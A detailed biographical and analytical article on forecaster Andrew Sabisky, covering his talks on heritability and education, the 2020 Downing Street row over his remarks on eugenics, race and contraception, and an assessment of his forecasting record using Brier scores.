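# Andrew Sabisky: forecaster and former Downing Street adviser

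## Education, talks and writing before 2020

Andrew Sabisky is a British forecaster and commentator on education and intelligence. In early 2020 he worked briefly at 10 Downing Street as a "contractor", his own word, and was neither a civil servant nor an appointed special adviser. He became widely known that February, when journalists uncovered his earlier remarks on eugenics, race and intelligence and he resigned. In his parting statement, which The New European printed in *Andrew Sabisky resigns over eugenics remarks*, he said he hoped Number 10 would hire more people with good "geopolitical forecasting track records". The press often called him a "superforecaster".

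### Forecasting tournaments and the Good Judgment name

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. A forecast of even odds on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, put hundreds of questions to five competing teams, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Kokotajlo (2019) recounts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the project recruited thousands of volunteers online, picked out the most accurate 2 per cent each year, and put them into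 teams for the next. About 70 per cent of this top group stayed in it from one year to the next, which is hard to explain by luck.

Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells forecasts. Its public website, Good Judgment Open, lets anyone make scored forecasts. A superforecaster was originally one of the top scorers in the project. "Superforecaster" is now also a title the company awards, and the press uses the word loosely.

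There is more than one way to become a Superforecaster. Malcolm Murray qualified in the project's third season, according to Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*. The Org's *Andreas Kostopoulos*, a business-directory entry, dates Kostopoulos's title to 2020 and mentions his accuracy on Good Judgment Open. Good results on that public site may therefore lead to the title, but simply having an account there does not confer it.

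Sabisky took up forecasting on the public platform at some point between 2014 and 2016, according to Laura McInerney's profile *Andrew Sabisky, political forecaster*, which the education newspaper Schools Week ran in the summer of 2016. She described him as "edging his way" towards becoming a super forecaster. His best Brier score was 0.22, and his score at the time was 0.3 after he failed to predict Brexit.

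### Education

McInerney reported that Sabisky was mostly educated at home, with two spells at private schools. He told her that home lessons took four hours in the morning and left the rest of the day for tennis, ballet or museums.

His university education is less well documented. In *Nature and Nurture*, the script of a talk he gave in September 2014, Sabisky introduced himself as "fresh from completing" a master's in educational psychology. McInerney dated his postgraduate study to the two years after he first wrote to the talk's organisers. Both accounts can be right if he wrote to them before finishing the degree, or if he continued studying after it. In May 2015 the programme of the London Conference on Intelligence (2015) listed his affiliation as the "Institute for Education, University of London", presumably the Institute of Education. This is his only recorded link to a university,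 and it does not establish where he took the master's. His first degree, if he has one, is unreported.

When the row broke, Bush (2020) called Sabisky an "educationalist" in *The Andrew Sabisky row raises questions for Dominic Cummings*. The word fits the subject of his talks better than his work history, since McInerney noted that, as of 2016, he had only ever been a full-time student.

### The ResearchED talk and the argument from heritability

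Sabisky came to notice through his session at the 2014 meeting of researchED, a conference series at which teachers and academics discuss educational research. According to McInerney, he asked why educators never talked about genetics. The meeting took place on 6 September at Raine's Foundation School, according to Optimus Education. In Schools Week's *researchED 2014 begins* (2014), researchED's founder, Tom Bennett, called it the biggest yet.

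Some of them had been talking about genes and schooling for a year, since a long essay on education by Dominic Cummings set off a public quarrel over the subject in October 2013. Cummings, who later brought Sabisky into Downing Street, was then leaving his post as adviser to the education secretary. Progress Educational Trust's *The Moral Maze* covers a BBC Radio 4 debate on the subject that same month. Meloni (2014), in *C is for complexity*, complained that the argument had not moved far beyond Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics. Still, Sabisky had some reason to find the subject awkward. The psychologist Kathryn Asbury, writing in the Spectator, called genetics in education "a modern taboo", even though more than 90 per cent of the primary teachers in one survey thought nature mattered at least as much as nurture for differences in how well pupils learn. Sabisky thanked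 Asbury in his script for her comments on a draft.

Sabisky spent most of the talk explaining twin studies. Identical twins share all their genes and non-identical twins share about half of those that vary, so if identical twins resemble each other more on some trait, genes are the likely reason. He showed how to calculate heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, by subtracting the non-identical twins' correlation from the identical twins' correlation and doubling the result. Subtracting heritability from the identical twins' correlation gives the share due to the environment that twins have in common, chiefly the family. The rest, 1 minus the identical twins' correlation, is due to the environment unique to each twin, chance and measurement error.

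Sabisky cited a heritability of 58 per cent and a shared-environment figure of 36 per cent for core subjects at GCSE, the exams English pupils sit at 16. Correlations of 0.94 for identical twins and 0.65 for fraternal twins would produce those figures. The calculation assumes that both kinds of twin share their surroundings to the same degree. Sabisky stated this as fact, though critics of twin research dispute it. He also pointed out that adoption studies, which have different weaknesses, give a similar picture.

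For most of the talk, he was careful about what such figures mean. He told the teachers that heritability describes a population, and that it is "meaningless" to ask what percentage of one person's intelligence comes from genes. Heritability also depends on circumstances, he said, and it describes only present conditions. In a society where half the children starve, environment will explain most of the differences in attainment, but the genetic share will rise if every child is fed and schooled alike, even though no genes have changed. Genes may partly explain why some pupils are disruptive, but better behaviour management could still improve the whole class while leaving the same children at the bottom of the ranking.

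One listener, a religious-education teacher who wrote about the day in *ResearchEd 2014* (2014), came away from the talk thinking that intervention can vastly improve behaviour, and that schools might move the whole bell curve even if they could not close the gap.

Specialists say much the same. Michael Thomas wrote in I'm a Scientist's *Nature vs nurture* (2015) that geneticists do not at all think of "heritable" abilities as beyond a teacher's reach, though the word can make them sound that way. A heritability of 58 per cent does not mean that schools control only the remaining 42. Nor does the figure predict what a new way of teaching reading would do, because the study did not include that method.

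At the end of the script, Sabisky turned to "achievement gaps". He argued that because individual differences in academic results come largely from genes, the money and time spent on closing the gaps may be wasted, and pursuing equality of outcome may be like hunting the Questing Beast, the monster that King Arthur's knights chase without success. This conclusion does not follow, because differences within a population can be highly heritable even when the gap between two groups inside it is wholly environmental. In the textbook illustration, mixed seed from one bag is sown in a fertile plot and a poor one. Genes explain why some plants grow taller than others within each plot, but the difference between the plots is entirely due to soil. Sabisky's own GCSE figures are also in tension with his conclusion, since they attribute a large share, 36 per cent, to the environment that children in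 a family have in common.

At the Wellington Festival of Education the following year, he supplied a missing premise, that abler people tend to earn more and pass on some of the relevant genes to their children. This makes some genetic contribution to the gap between rich and poor pupils plausible. It does not show how large that contribution is, which anyone deciding whether to give up on closing the gap would need to know.

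During the 2020 row, the geneticist Adam Rutherford suggested that Sabisky and Cummings were "bewitched" by science they did not understand, as Woodcock (2020) reported in *Boris Johnson aide condemned over 'morally repugnant' views on eugenics*. That verdict is too sweeping for the 2014 script, in which Sabisky got the standard cautions right but then drew a conclusion those cautions should have prevented.

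### From genes to policy

In the Wellington talk, Sabisky also proposed changing how the pupil premium, the extra money English schools receive for children from poorer homes, is allocated. He wanted to base it on measured ability instead, as a teacher's blog post, *Why can't we talk about intellegence* (2015), records. He put the correlation between IQ at 11 and GCSE results at about 0.8, against 0.3 for family income, and he expected much of the money to reach the same children anyway, because income and ability are correlated. Jamie Martin, a former special adviser at the Department for Education, made the same proposal a year later in Tes' *Inherent intelligence has more impact than grit* (2016). But a measure that predicts which children will struggle doesn't necessarily show where extra money would help most. A bright child from a poor home would also lose out, though whether that matters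 depends on what one thinks the premium is for.

About a month earlier, on 10 May 2015, he had given a paper to the London Conference on Intelligence on early childhood programmes, which governments in Britain and America were then promoting as a way to raise children's cognitive ability. He argued that much of the case for them was unsound and that academic programmes for older children looked more promising. Part of his evidence concerned the hearing children of deaf parents, whom he treated as a case of severe but specific deprivation. This is an ingenious but imperfect test of how much early experience matters, because a child whose parents sign fluently hears less speech but is not deprived of language. The psychologist James Thompson (2015), in *Is it worth giving children pre-school education?*, thought that Sabisky had made a good case, and admitted that he had himself favoured early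 intervention for most of his career. Thompson was a friendly reviewer, since he had also opened the conference.

The other people at the event later mattered more than Sabisky's paper. Several other speakers compared the intelligence of races or ethnic groups, a subject his abstract does not mention. *Unravelling Westminster's secret influence network*, by the anti-racism campaign group HOPE not hate, describes the event as a gathering of eugenicists and far-right activists.

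In January 2016 he reviewed *The Welfare Trait*, by the academic Adam Perkins, for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. Perkins argued that childhood disadvantage damages personality, that the welfare state leads to more births in disadvantaged homes, and that the two together produce more people who avoid work. Sabisky was enthusiastic about the book and, in a passage that Tax Research UK quotes, wrote that Perkins would face a "howling hate mob" if it were better known. PoliticsHome's *EXCL Tory adviser Andrew Sabisky suggested welfare claimants are 'less conscientious'* reports that he thought the evidence supported the "intuitive idea" that habitual claimants tend to be less conscientious and agreeable than average. It also reports that he praised Perkins for proposing to set benefits at a level where such claimants would not have more children than people in work. He also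 favoured looser rules on childcare and housing to help people with "pro-social personalities" have more children.

The publisher, Palgrave, used the review to promote the book. Perkins had relied on a study of welfare reform and fertility by the economists Brewer, Ratcliffe and Smith to work out the size of his effect, and in March they published a critical response, *A comment on the use of results* (2016). Sabisky later added a note to his review saying that he had been unaware of "surprisingly basic errors" in the research and would otherwise have written in a different tone. The institute eventually took the review down, according to Politics and Insights' *Adam Perkins, Conservative narratives and neuro-neoliberalism* (2016). The note is to his credit, but it is also an admission that he had recommended a policy on who should have children without checking the numbers behind it.

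There is little information about his broadcasting. The teacher's blog post lists a podcast interview he gave on genetics and education. The New European illustrated its report of his resignation with a picture of him on the BBC's *Daily Politics*, but the caption does not give a date or topic.

### Embryos, modafinil and the Schools Week profile

When McInerney interviewed him in the summer of 2016, Sabisky was 24 and a regular at education conferences. He told her that intelligence is mostly hereditary, with about 20 per cent due to environment. Two years earlier, he had put the heritability of IQ at 50 to 80 per cent. He regarded IQ as a general indicator of how well the brain is working, and accepted her comparison with taking a heart rate to check physical health.

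He then turned to eugenics, which he defined as selecting "for" good things. He asked McInerney whether, if she were having IVF and had nine embryos to choose from, she would pick the smartest. She said no. He then asked whether she would pick the healthiest, or the one least prone to schizophrenia or depression. She sighed, because she could see that if the genes for health and intelligence overlap, a yes to this question is in effect a yes to the first. It is a good debating move, but it proves less than it seems to. The overlap is partial, and a parent who screens out a serious illness has not agreed to rank the remaining embryos by IQ. Sabisky's claim that high IQ has no drawback except short-sightedness would need considerable evidence, and he offered none in the interview. When the passage resurfaced in 2020, UnHerd defended it as a set of provocative questions that his critics had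 mistaken for a commitment to eugenics in practice.

The exchange about modafinil is harder to read that way. McInerney explained that modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, also cuts healthy people's need for sleep by two-thirds and seems to sharpen the mind. There is some evidence that it slightly raises the risk of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin condition, in children, and US regulators had not approved it for them. Sabisky argued that more hours in good classrooms improve results, above all for poorer pupils, so a drug that frees up waking hours could do a lot of good. He concluded that giving it to everyone once a week was "probably worth a dead kid once a year".

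McInerney was aghast. Sabisky answered that he was himself uneasy about the ethics of many of the things he discussed, but that one had to keep feelings apart from "the facts of the matter". That distinction is fair and covers his statements about heritability, but it does not cover his claim about the drug. How often the drug harms children and how much they would learn in the extra hours are factual questions, though he put no figure on the learning. Whether the gain is worth a child's life is a value judgement, and he had just made it. He had also made value judgements in January, when he praised a plan to influence who has children and added proposals of his own.

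When McInerney asked whether parents with low IQs should teach children with low IQs at home, Sabisky said yes, because a class of one or two is so productive. He also said that "demography is not destiny", and that schools should stop focusing on a gap they could not erase and make each child "the best person they can be".

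## The Downing Street contract, the resignation and his public work since

### An advertisement and a week's work

On 2 January 2020, three weeks after Boris Johnson won a general election, his chief adviser Dominic Cummings used his personal blog to invite outsiders to apply for work in Downing Street. Then Do Better's *UK Government looking for weirdo with skills* reproduces his list of the people he wanted, which began with data scientists and economists and ended with "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". He also thought the government could extend prediction tournaments, of the kind Tetlock's team had won, to clusters of questions on a theme such as Brexit. Sabisky, a forecaster with unorthodox opinions, fitted the advertisement well.

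Cummings said he would hire some recruits as special advisers, the political appointees who serve ministers, and perhaps some as officials. Applicants were to write to a Gmail address rather than a government one, according to CNN's *Boris Johnson's adviser who voiced support for eugenics has resigned*. Within a fortnight an MP asked whether the post complied with the code of conduct for special advisers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Policy Advisers* (2020). Oliver Dowden, the minister who replied, referred to an earlier answer.

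That same month, Sabisky was photographed outside Number 10 with Michael Story and Tom Liptay, the founders of the forecasting start-up Maby. Story posted the picture on Twitter. By 18 February Story had made his account private and officials were refusing to discuss his and Liptay's status, according to *Downing Street under fire over hiring of aide*, a Guardian and Reuters report in The Irish Times. The photograph does not establish that any of the three was working for the government in January.

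Sabisky's contract ran for six working days, from Monday 10 February to Monday 17 February, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Andrew Sabisky* (2020). He was a protégé of Cummings, and the timing was bad for him. Some Conservative MPs were already unhappy about Cummings's power in Downing Street, and on the Thursday Sajid Javid resigned as Chancellor in a dispute over Cummings's control of ministers' advisers.

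### What he had written

The Times reported on Sabisky's old writings on Saturday 15 February, according to CNN. The Mail on Sunday then reported his comment about compulsory contraception, according to PoliticsHome's *New Downing Street adviser called for universal contraception to stop permanent underclass*, and that comment became the main focus of the row. Sabisky retweeted the Times article but said nothing else about it until the Monday.

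Sabisky had posted the comment in 2014 under an entry on Cummings's blog. As CNN quoted it, he proposed a law that would make everyone start using long-term contraception when they reached puberty. He called this "one way to get around" the problem of unplanned pregnancies "creating a permanent underclass", and added: "Vaccination laws give it a precedent, I would argue."

According to BioNews, a publication on genetics and fertility, Cummings had been writing about a conference at Google's headquarters in California, where the topics included the genetics of intelligence, embryo selection and genome editing. In his reply, Sabisky speculated about how likely and desirable "global embryo selection" was, and raised mandatory contraception as part of the same discussion.

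The words "one way" leave some room to read this as a thought experiment, but that reading is weaker because he also argues, in the sentence about vaccination, that the law could justify such a measure. The argument is poor because vaccination laws protect other people from infection, and many only make vaccination a condition of attending school. Sabisky's measure would have legally required every adolescent to use long-term contraception in order to change which children were born.

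The remark about race also dates from 2014. CNN reported that Sabisky had suggested on "another website", which it did not name, that black Americans have a lower average IQ than white Americans. A Financial Times report, carried in The Irish Times as *Johnson adviser quits over comments on eugenics and race*, attributed the comment more cautiously to "an account in Mr Sabisky's name". According to the report, he had put the IQs of black people at 75 or lower, which he called "close to the typical boundary for mild mental retardation". Merrick instead reported in the Independent article *Boris Johnson told to sack adviser who backed compulsory contraception* that he had said *more* black people were close to that boundary.

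These are different claims. Merrick's version is that a larger share of the lower-scoring group falls below a low cut-off, which follows if two groups' average scores differ. The Financial Times wording, read literally, puts black people in general below 75, which does not follow even from a large difference in averages. If one group averaged 100 and another 85, with the usual spread of 15 points, about 5 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second would score under 75, so three-quarters of the second group would still be above it.

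The milder version is still objectionable, mainly because of the conclusions Sabisky drew from such figures. According to the Guardian and Reuters report in The Irish Times, he argued that differences in intelligence between races and social classes were largely hereditary, and that positive discrimination and early intervention therefore had little point. Many American studies have found a difference in average test scores, but averages cannot establish what causes it. Twin studies cannot either, as the example of the seeds in two plots shows.

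There is also good evidence that environments can shift the scores of whole populations. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, a pattern named after the researcher James Flynn, and that is too fast for genetic change to explain. Genetic studies have not shown that Sabisky is right. They identified variants linked to test performance mostly by studying people with European ancestry. Those variants predict performance much less well in other groups, so adding them up is an unreliable way to compare races. Clinicians diagnose an intellectual disability only if a person also has difficulties in everyday life, so a score below the "boundary" is not enough.

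The third remark, about people on benefits, came from Sabisky's January 2016 review of *The Welfare Trait*. PoliticsHome's *Downing Street adviser quits amid row over past comments on eugenics* quoted his view that long-term claimants are "less conscientious and agreeable than the average person".

Journalists also returned to his remarks on modafinil and embryos in the 2016 Schools Week interview, and to a tweet in which he called women's sport "more comparable to the Paralympics than it is to men's". Bush stressed that Sabisky had been 21 when he wrote on Cummings's blog. His age is a fair point about the 2014 comments, but a weaker defence of the review and the interview, which came two years later and show that he was still interested in who should have children.

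### Thirty-two refusals and a resignation

On Monday 17 February, reporters asked the Prime Minister's official spokesman whether Johnson agreed with Sabisky. PoliticsHome counted 32 refusals to disavow the remarks outright. The spokesman said only that Johnson's views were well publicised and well documented, and declined to discuss Sabisky's role, beliefs or hiring.

By then the complaints extended beyond Labour, which had called for his removal over the weekend. Merrick reported signs of a revolt among other advisers, and one government official asked the Financial Times, "Would a minister survive if remarks like that came to light?" The Conservative MP William Wragg tweeted that there was "no way to defend" Sabisky's presence in Number 10, and Caroline Nokes, a former minister, wrote that there must be no place in government for such views.

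Labour's Chris Bryant went further and worried that Number 10 had hired Sabisky "because of these views, not despite them". His suspicion had some basis, since the contraception comment had been on Cummings's own website for about six years, under a post on closely related subjects. But this does not show that Cummings had read the comment or agreed with it. One of his friends told CNN that to him "a lot of this stuff is a discussion point, or philosophical banter". Cummings's stated enthusiasm for forecasting tournaments is enough to explain the hire, but it does not explain why nobody checked Sabisky's writings or, if someone did, why they were untroubled.

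Sabisky resigned that evening in a series of tweets. He wrote that the "media hysteria about my old stuff online" was "mad", but that he had wanted to help the government and not be a distraction. He had "signed up to do real work", not to be "in the middle of a giant character assassination", and he hoped the media would "learn to stop selective quoting". He did not apologise or withdraw any of the remarks, and he appeared to accept that they were his by calling them "my old stuff".

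Joe Mulhall, of the campaign group HOPE not hate, replied that the full context was worse, and he was right about much of it. Sabisky made the contraception comment in a discussion about selecting embryos on a global scale. The welfare remark came from a review that also praised a plan to use benefit levels to influence family size. At the 2015 conference where Sabisky spoke on early childhood programmes, several speakers compared the intelligence of races.

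The context does help Sabisky on two points, however. The Financial Times's paraphrase of his claim about race was cruder than the version in Merrick's report, and he later admitted, in a note on the welfare review, that the research behind it was faulty. He mentioned neither point in his resignation tweets. He also did not identify any quotation that a journalist had cut misleadingly, so readers could not judge his complaint.

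### What ministers disclosed about the job

The day after the resignation, Labour's chairman, Ian Lavery, wrote to Johnson asking how Sabisky had been hired, whether anyone had vetted him, and whether Johnson shared his views. Another Labour MP, Stephen Doughty, put similar questions to Sir Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service. Over the next three weeks, ministers and officials gave partial answers in Parliament.

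Johnson addressed the question of his own views on 26 February, nine days after the spokesman's 32 refusals to answer it. Martin Docherty-Hughes, an SNP member whose brother was born with cerebral palsy, asked why Sabisky had not been removed as soon as his views came to light. Johnson replied, "I certainly do not share those views", and added that nobody in the government did, as Streetguide's *Engagements* (2020) records. The next day a Cabinet Office minister, Chloe Smith, told MPs that the views had no place in the government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2020).

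The government said Sabisky was a contractor, not a special adviser. MPs suspected the distinction was a way round the rules. Richard Thomson of the SNP asked whether a political adviser hired as a contractor could escape the vetting and prime ministerial approval that special advisers need. According to Streetguide's *Topical Questions* (2020), Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, answered only that contractors and special advisers were different and that every department had contractors.

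Sedwill was more forthcoming on 10 March, when he gave evidence to a Commons committee in a session published as *The work of the Cabinet Office* (2020). The committee's new chairman was William Wragg, who had tweeted three weeks earlier that Sabisky had to go. Sedwill confirmed that the Prime Minister does not approve contractors, according to The Guardian's live blog *Cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill to be questioned by MPs* (2020), archived by News Sniffer. The form of the contract therefore mattered, because it allowed someone to work at the centre of government, reportedly in meetings with the Prime Minister, without the approval that a special adviser would have needed.

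Peter Bone, a Conservative backbencher, proposed that senior special advisers should appear before a select committee before their appointment. Smith thought the existing processes adequate. Bone's proposal would not have applied to Sabisky, who was not a special adviser.

Who hired him is less certain. CNN said Cummings did, the Financial Times described Sabisky as hired to work for Cummings, and the Guardian and Reuters report said he appeared to be the first recruit from the January post. These reports all suggest that Cummings hired him, but the government never confirmed it. On 2 March Smith gave the same standard reply to a batch of written questions, including whether the Prime Minister or the Cabinet Secretary had approved the hiring. She confirmed his dates and contractor status, and said that the government does not normally name line managers or comment on recruitment. Streetguide's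 *Special Advisers* (2020) shows that Ed Davey, a Liberal Democrat, got the same reply when he asked how many other advisers had come in on the same terms.

Sabisky's pay is also undisclosed. Sedwill thought he had been on a day rate. An MP who asked for the figure received the standard reply and was told that departments pay contractors from their own budgets.

Exactly what Sabisky worked on in Downing Street remains unclear. Insiders told the Financial Times that he worked on forecasting, and the paper reported that his role covered the government's strategic defence review and other policy areas. Woodcock wrote of an "as-yet-unnamed project" in *This isn't the end for Dominic Cummings' Whitehall shake-up*. When Labour's Bill Esterson asked Gove whether Sabisky had been recruited for the defence review, Gove said that Sabisky "was dismissed before the review embarked on its work".

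That is not a denial, because Number 10 could have recruited him for a review that had yet to start. Doughty pointed out that civil servants had been preparing it for some time before Johnson announced it on 26 February. Asked whether Sabisky had met any of them, Gove said, "I have no idea." Officials had told the Financial Times that Sabisky attended several meetings with Johnson, but Smith's written reply cited a long-standing practice of not disclosing details of internal meetings. If Sabisky finished any work in his six days with Number 10, none of it has become public.

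The official position on vetting shifted a little. Smith told the Commons that to say the system did not work would be "a breach of national security", according to Parallel Parliament, and she said in her written reply that it was inappropriate to discuss any individual's checks. Eight days after that reply, Sedwill said he thought Sabisky had received security clearance, and that Sabisky would only have attended meetings for which it was sufficient. He promised to write to the committee about which checks had taken place. The available checks range from a basic one to "developed vetting", the most searching.

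Confirmation that Sabisky had been vetted would not have settled the political question. Security vetting mainly checks whether someone can be trusted with secrets, and a person can pass it despite having published opinions that a government will not defend. Journalists had needed only a few days to find Sabisky's.

It remains unclear whether Sabisky left by choice. He wrote that he had "decided to resign", and Number 10 confirmed that he had quit. The Financial Times reported that he had been "forced to quit", while the Guardian and Reuters report mentioned "widespread reports that he had been ordered to step down". Gove's word "dismissed" is the strongest evidence that he was forced out, since it came from the responsible minister, on the record in the Commons. But Gove used it in passing, in an answer about something else, and that same morning Smith said only that Sabisky had "left the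 employment of the Government".

The accounts can be reconciled, because employers often let people resign instead of sacking them. Number 10 had stood by him all day but he had left by that night, which suggests that someone there changed their mind. Who told him, and in what terms, is not public, so the safest description is that he resigned under pressure.

### Since February 2020

Sabisky's resignation tweets are his most recent dated public statements that are easy to find. Searches for his name return no later article, newsletter or forecasting post, and no stated view on AI.

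## What his forecasting record shows, and whether it justified the job

The morning after Sabisky resigned, reporters asked Dominic Cummings whether he regretted the hire. He told them to read Philip Tetlock on superforecasters "instead of political pundits who don't know what they're talking about" (Dunn, 2020, *Better explanations translate into better predictions*). Cummings was defending Sabisky as a forecaster, so his argument depends on how good a forecaster Sabisky was.

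### How the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters

The project found its top 2 per cent by ranking the volunteers at the end of each season. A season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). A good result over that many questions is much less likely to be luck than a good result over five.

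According to Kokotajlo, the best forecaster in the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. A forecaster who gave even odds to every possible answer would have scored 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, presumably because some questions had more than two answers. Someone who was always 80 per cent sure and right 80 per cent of the time would have scored 0.32 and finished around the middle of the field.

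Seventy per cent of superforecasters kept their status each year, and across all the volunteers, scores in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with scores in the next. Both figures are signs of lasting skill. The project's own paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that the top group stayed accurate two years running, whereas forecasters who had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

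Working in teams probably gave superforecasters some of that staying power. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that in all four years, forecasters in teams were more accurate than those working alone. A superforecaster working alone in a government office might therefore do somewhat worse than the tournament results suggest.

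### Whether Sabisky held the title

Sabisky was almost certainly not a superforecaster in the original sense. The tournament ended in 2015, and in the summer of 2016 McInerney still described him as "edging his way" towards becoming one. Good Judgment Inc could have given him its own superforecaster title in the next three and a half years, but there is no public evidence that it did. Searches turn up no company statement about him and no Good Judgment Open profile in his name. He could still have held the title, since people can forecast on the site under a pseudonym and the company has no obligation to comment on individuals.

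Most journalists in 2020 were careful to attribute the word "superforecaster" to Sabisky himself. Progress Educational Trust called him "self-described", Dunn wrote "self-proclaimed", and the BBC's explainer *Andrew Sabisky: What is superforecasting?* said that he "has described himself as a superforecaster". Neither Dunn nor the BBC quoted him using the word, so it is not clear where or when he did. In his resignation tweets he mentioned forecasting track records but did not use the word.

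Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* distinguishes the company's Superforecasters from the best forecasters on Metaculus, another prediction site, and describes superforecasting as a "specific, research-backed, team-based process". Good Judgment has a commercial reason to define the term narrowly, but its definition is closer to the original research than the loose press usage is, and a good personal score on a public website would not meet it.

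### What a score of 0.22 or 0.3 means

If Sabisky's title cannot be confirmed, the scores he gave McInerney are the next best evidence. The Brier score takes the probability a forecaster gave to each possible answer, subtracts 1 if that answer came true or 0 if it did not, squares the result and adds up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer proves correct and 0 if not. Organisers usually calculate this for each day a question is open, average the daily scores, and then average across questions.

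The Brexit referendum makes a useful example. According to the BBC, which credited the figure to Bloomberg, superforecasters put the chance of a Leave vote at 23 per cent in June 2016. That left 77 per cent for Remain. Leave won, so the forecast scores

(0.23 − 1)² + (0.77 − 0)² = 0.593 + 0.593 ≈ 1.19

This score is more than twice as bad as the 0.5 that a forecast of even odds would have scored. Had Remain won, the same forecast would have scored about 0.11. One bad result does not show that the forecast was foolish, because events with a 23 per cent chance happen nearly one time in four. If a forecaster's 23 per cent forecasts come true 23 per cent of the time, their average score will be about 0.35.

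Sabisky did not publish the probability he had given to Leave, so nobody can calculate exactly how much the referendum contributed to his slide from 0.22 to 0.3. But suppose he had held the same 23 per cent for as long as the question was open, and had answered 11 earlier questions with an average of 0.22. His new average would be

(11 × 0.22 + 1.19) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.30

If he had answered 100 questions before it, the same miss would have moved his average only from 0.22 to 0.23. Even the worst possible score, 2, would have raised his average from 0.22 to 0.30 only if he had answered about 21 questions before it. So if the referendum question alone caused the slide, he had answered a couple of dozen questions at most, far fewer than in one season of the Good Judgment Project. He may instead have already slipped from his best score before the vote, or missed several related questions at once. Without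 knowing how many questions he had answered, nobody can tell how much of his 0.22 was skill.

A raw score also doesn't show whether Sabisky was better than other people. He called 0.22 "pretty good", and it is much better than guessing, but some questions are far easier than others. Forecasters who only answer whether unlikely things will happen next month can get excellent scores by saying "probably not" every time. The useful comparison is with the median, the middle score among everyone who answered the same questions.

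Samotsvety, a team of competitive forecasters, lists many of its members' scores on Good Judgment Open alongside the median for the same questions. In May 2023, Vidur Kapur had a score of 0.276 against a median of 0.372, and Jonathan Mann had 0.156 against a median of 0.246. Both hold the company's title. A score of 0.3 would have been about a fifth better than the median on Kapur's questions and about a fifth worse than the median on Mann's. Because the median on Sabisky's questions is not public, his 0.3 could come from a very good forecaster or a rather poor one.

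Researchers standardise scores to adjust for question difficulty. They subtract the average score on a question from each person's score and divide by the spread of the scores, as Atanasov and Himmelstein explain. If everyone else on the site also expected Remain, Sabisky's Brexit miss may have hardly hurt his standing, even though it worsened his raw average. His score of 0.22 may likewise have been ordinary if his questions were easy.

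Even the median depends on who else is forecasting. Sabisky told McInerney that a group of first-year students from a Texas university had joined the site and been "dreadful". "They made us all look like complete geniuses!" he said. Beating a crowd that includes students who signed up for a class is less impressive than beating the volunteers in the original tournament.

### His predictions in 2016

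McInerney also asked Sabisky what would happen next in politics. They spoke in the week after the referendum, when the Conservatives were looking for a leader to replace David Cameron. She named Boris Johnson and Theresa May as the front-runners. "I do think it will be Boris," Sabisky said. Johnson pulled out of the contest that week, on 30 June, and May became Prime Minister on 13 July.

This forecast was wrong, but he gave no probability, so the size of the error is unknown. A 60 per cent forecast for Johnson would have scored 0.72 and a 90 per cent forecast 1.62. Johnson became Prime Minister in 2019, but McInerney had asked who the next Prime Minister would be.

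She also asked whether grammar schools, the state schools that select pupils by ability, would return within two years. His "gut answer" was no, if Johnson won. Johnson did not win, so a tournament would have cancelled the question. May proposed new grammar schools in September 2016 and dropped the plan after losing her majority in the June 2017 election. An unconditional "no" would have been right, because the law still barred new ones in the summer of 2018, though the government had offered money for existing ones to expand.

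His reasoning was less successful. He expected Michael Gove to have power over education whoever became Prime Minister. He thought grammar schools would be irrelevant because Gove cared about academies, which are state schools outside local authority control. May sacked Gove from the cabinet the day after she took office. Grammar schools then became her best-known education policy, until an election result ended it.

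Sabisky said he had no idea who the next education secretary would be, but expected someone "non-descript and fairly bland". May chose Justine Greening, who was less combative than Gove. Some would count that as a correct prediction, but there is no agreed test for blandness. Sabisky knew the difference between a remark like this and a proper forecast, since he said the choice "would make for a very good forecasting tournament".

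Apart from his referendum forecast, the only predictions of his that outsiders can easily check are a few quick answers he gave a journalist in an unusually chaotic week. Judging his ability by them would be unfair. Later forecasts of his with a date and a probability are hard to find, so the public record doesn't show whether he improved between 2016 and his arrival at Number 10.

### The case for hiring him

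Cummings's defence was one sentence long. To justify the hire, it needs four premises:

1. Forecasting tournaments identify people with lasting skill.
2. Sabisky had that skill.
3. Skill at short-term questions with clear answers carries over to policy advice.
4. The benefit of hiring him outweighed the objections to his views.

The evidence for lasting forecasting skill is good, and even one of Cummings's sharpest critics accepted it. Andrew Adonis, a Labour peer who had run the Number 10 policy unit under Tony Blair, took up the invitation to read Tetlock. In *Superforecasting can be a tremendously useful tool*, he called the method "ideologically neutral" and wanted the government to use it more.

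Cummings overstated what the research shows about pundits, though. Tetlock told the New Statesman that the experts in his earlier studies were unimpressive on average but showed "marked individual differences". He also pointed out that, besides predicting, pundits tell stories, draw lessons from history and make moral and political judgements. A poor forecaster may still be worth reading on whether a policy is fair.

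The claim that Sabisky himself had the skill is the weakest part of the case. Tetlock's book came out in 2015, so it cannot show what Sabisky had achieved by 2020. In his published comments to the New Statesman and the BBC, Tetlock said nothing about Sabisky's ability. Adonis called Sabisky a superforecaster but gave no evidence. He also called him an "Oxbridge disruptor", although Sabisky's only recorded university link is to the Institute of Education in London. Adonis's article is therefore not a reliable guide to Sabisky's qualifications.

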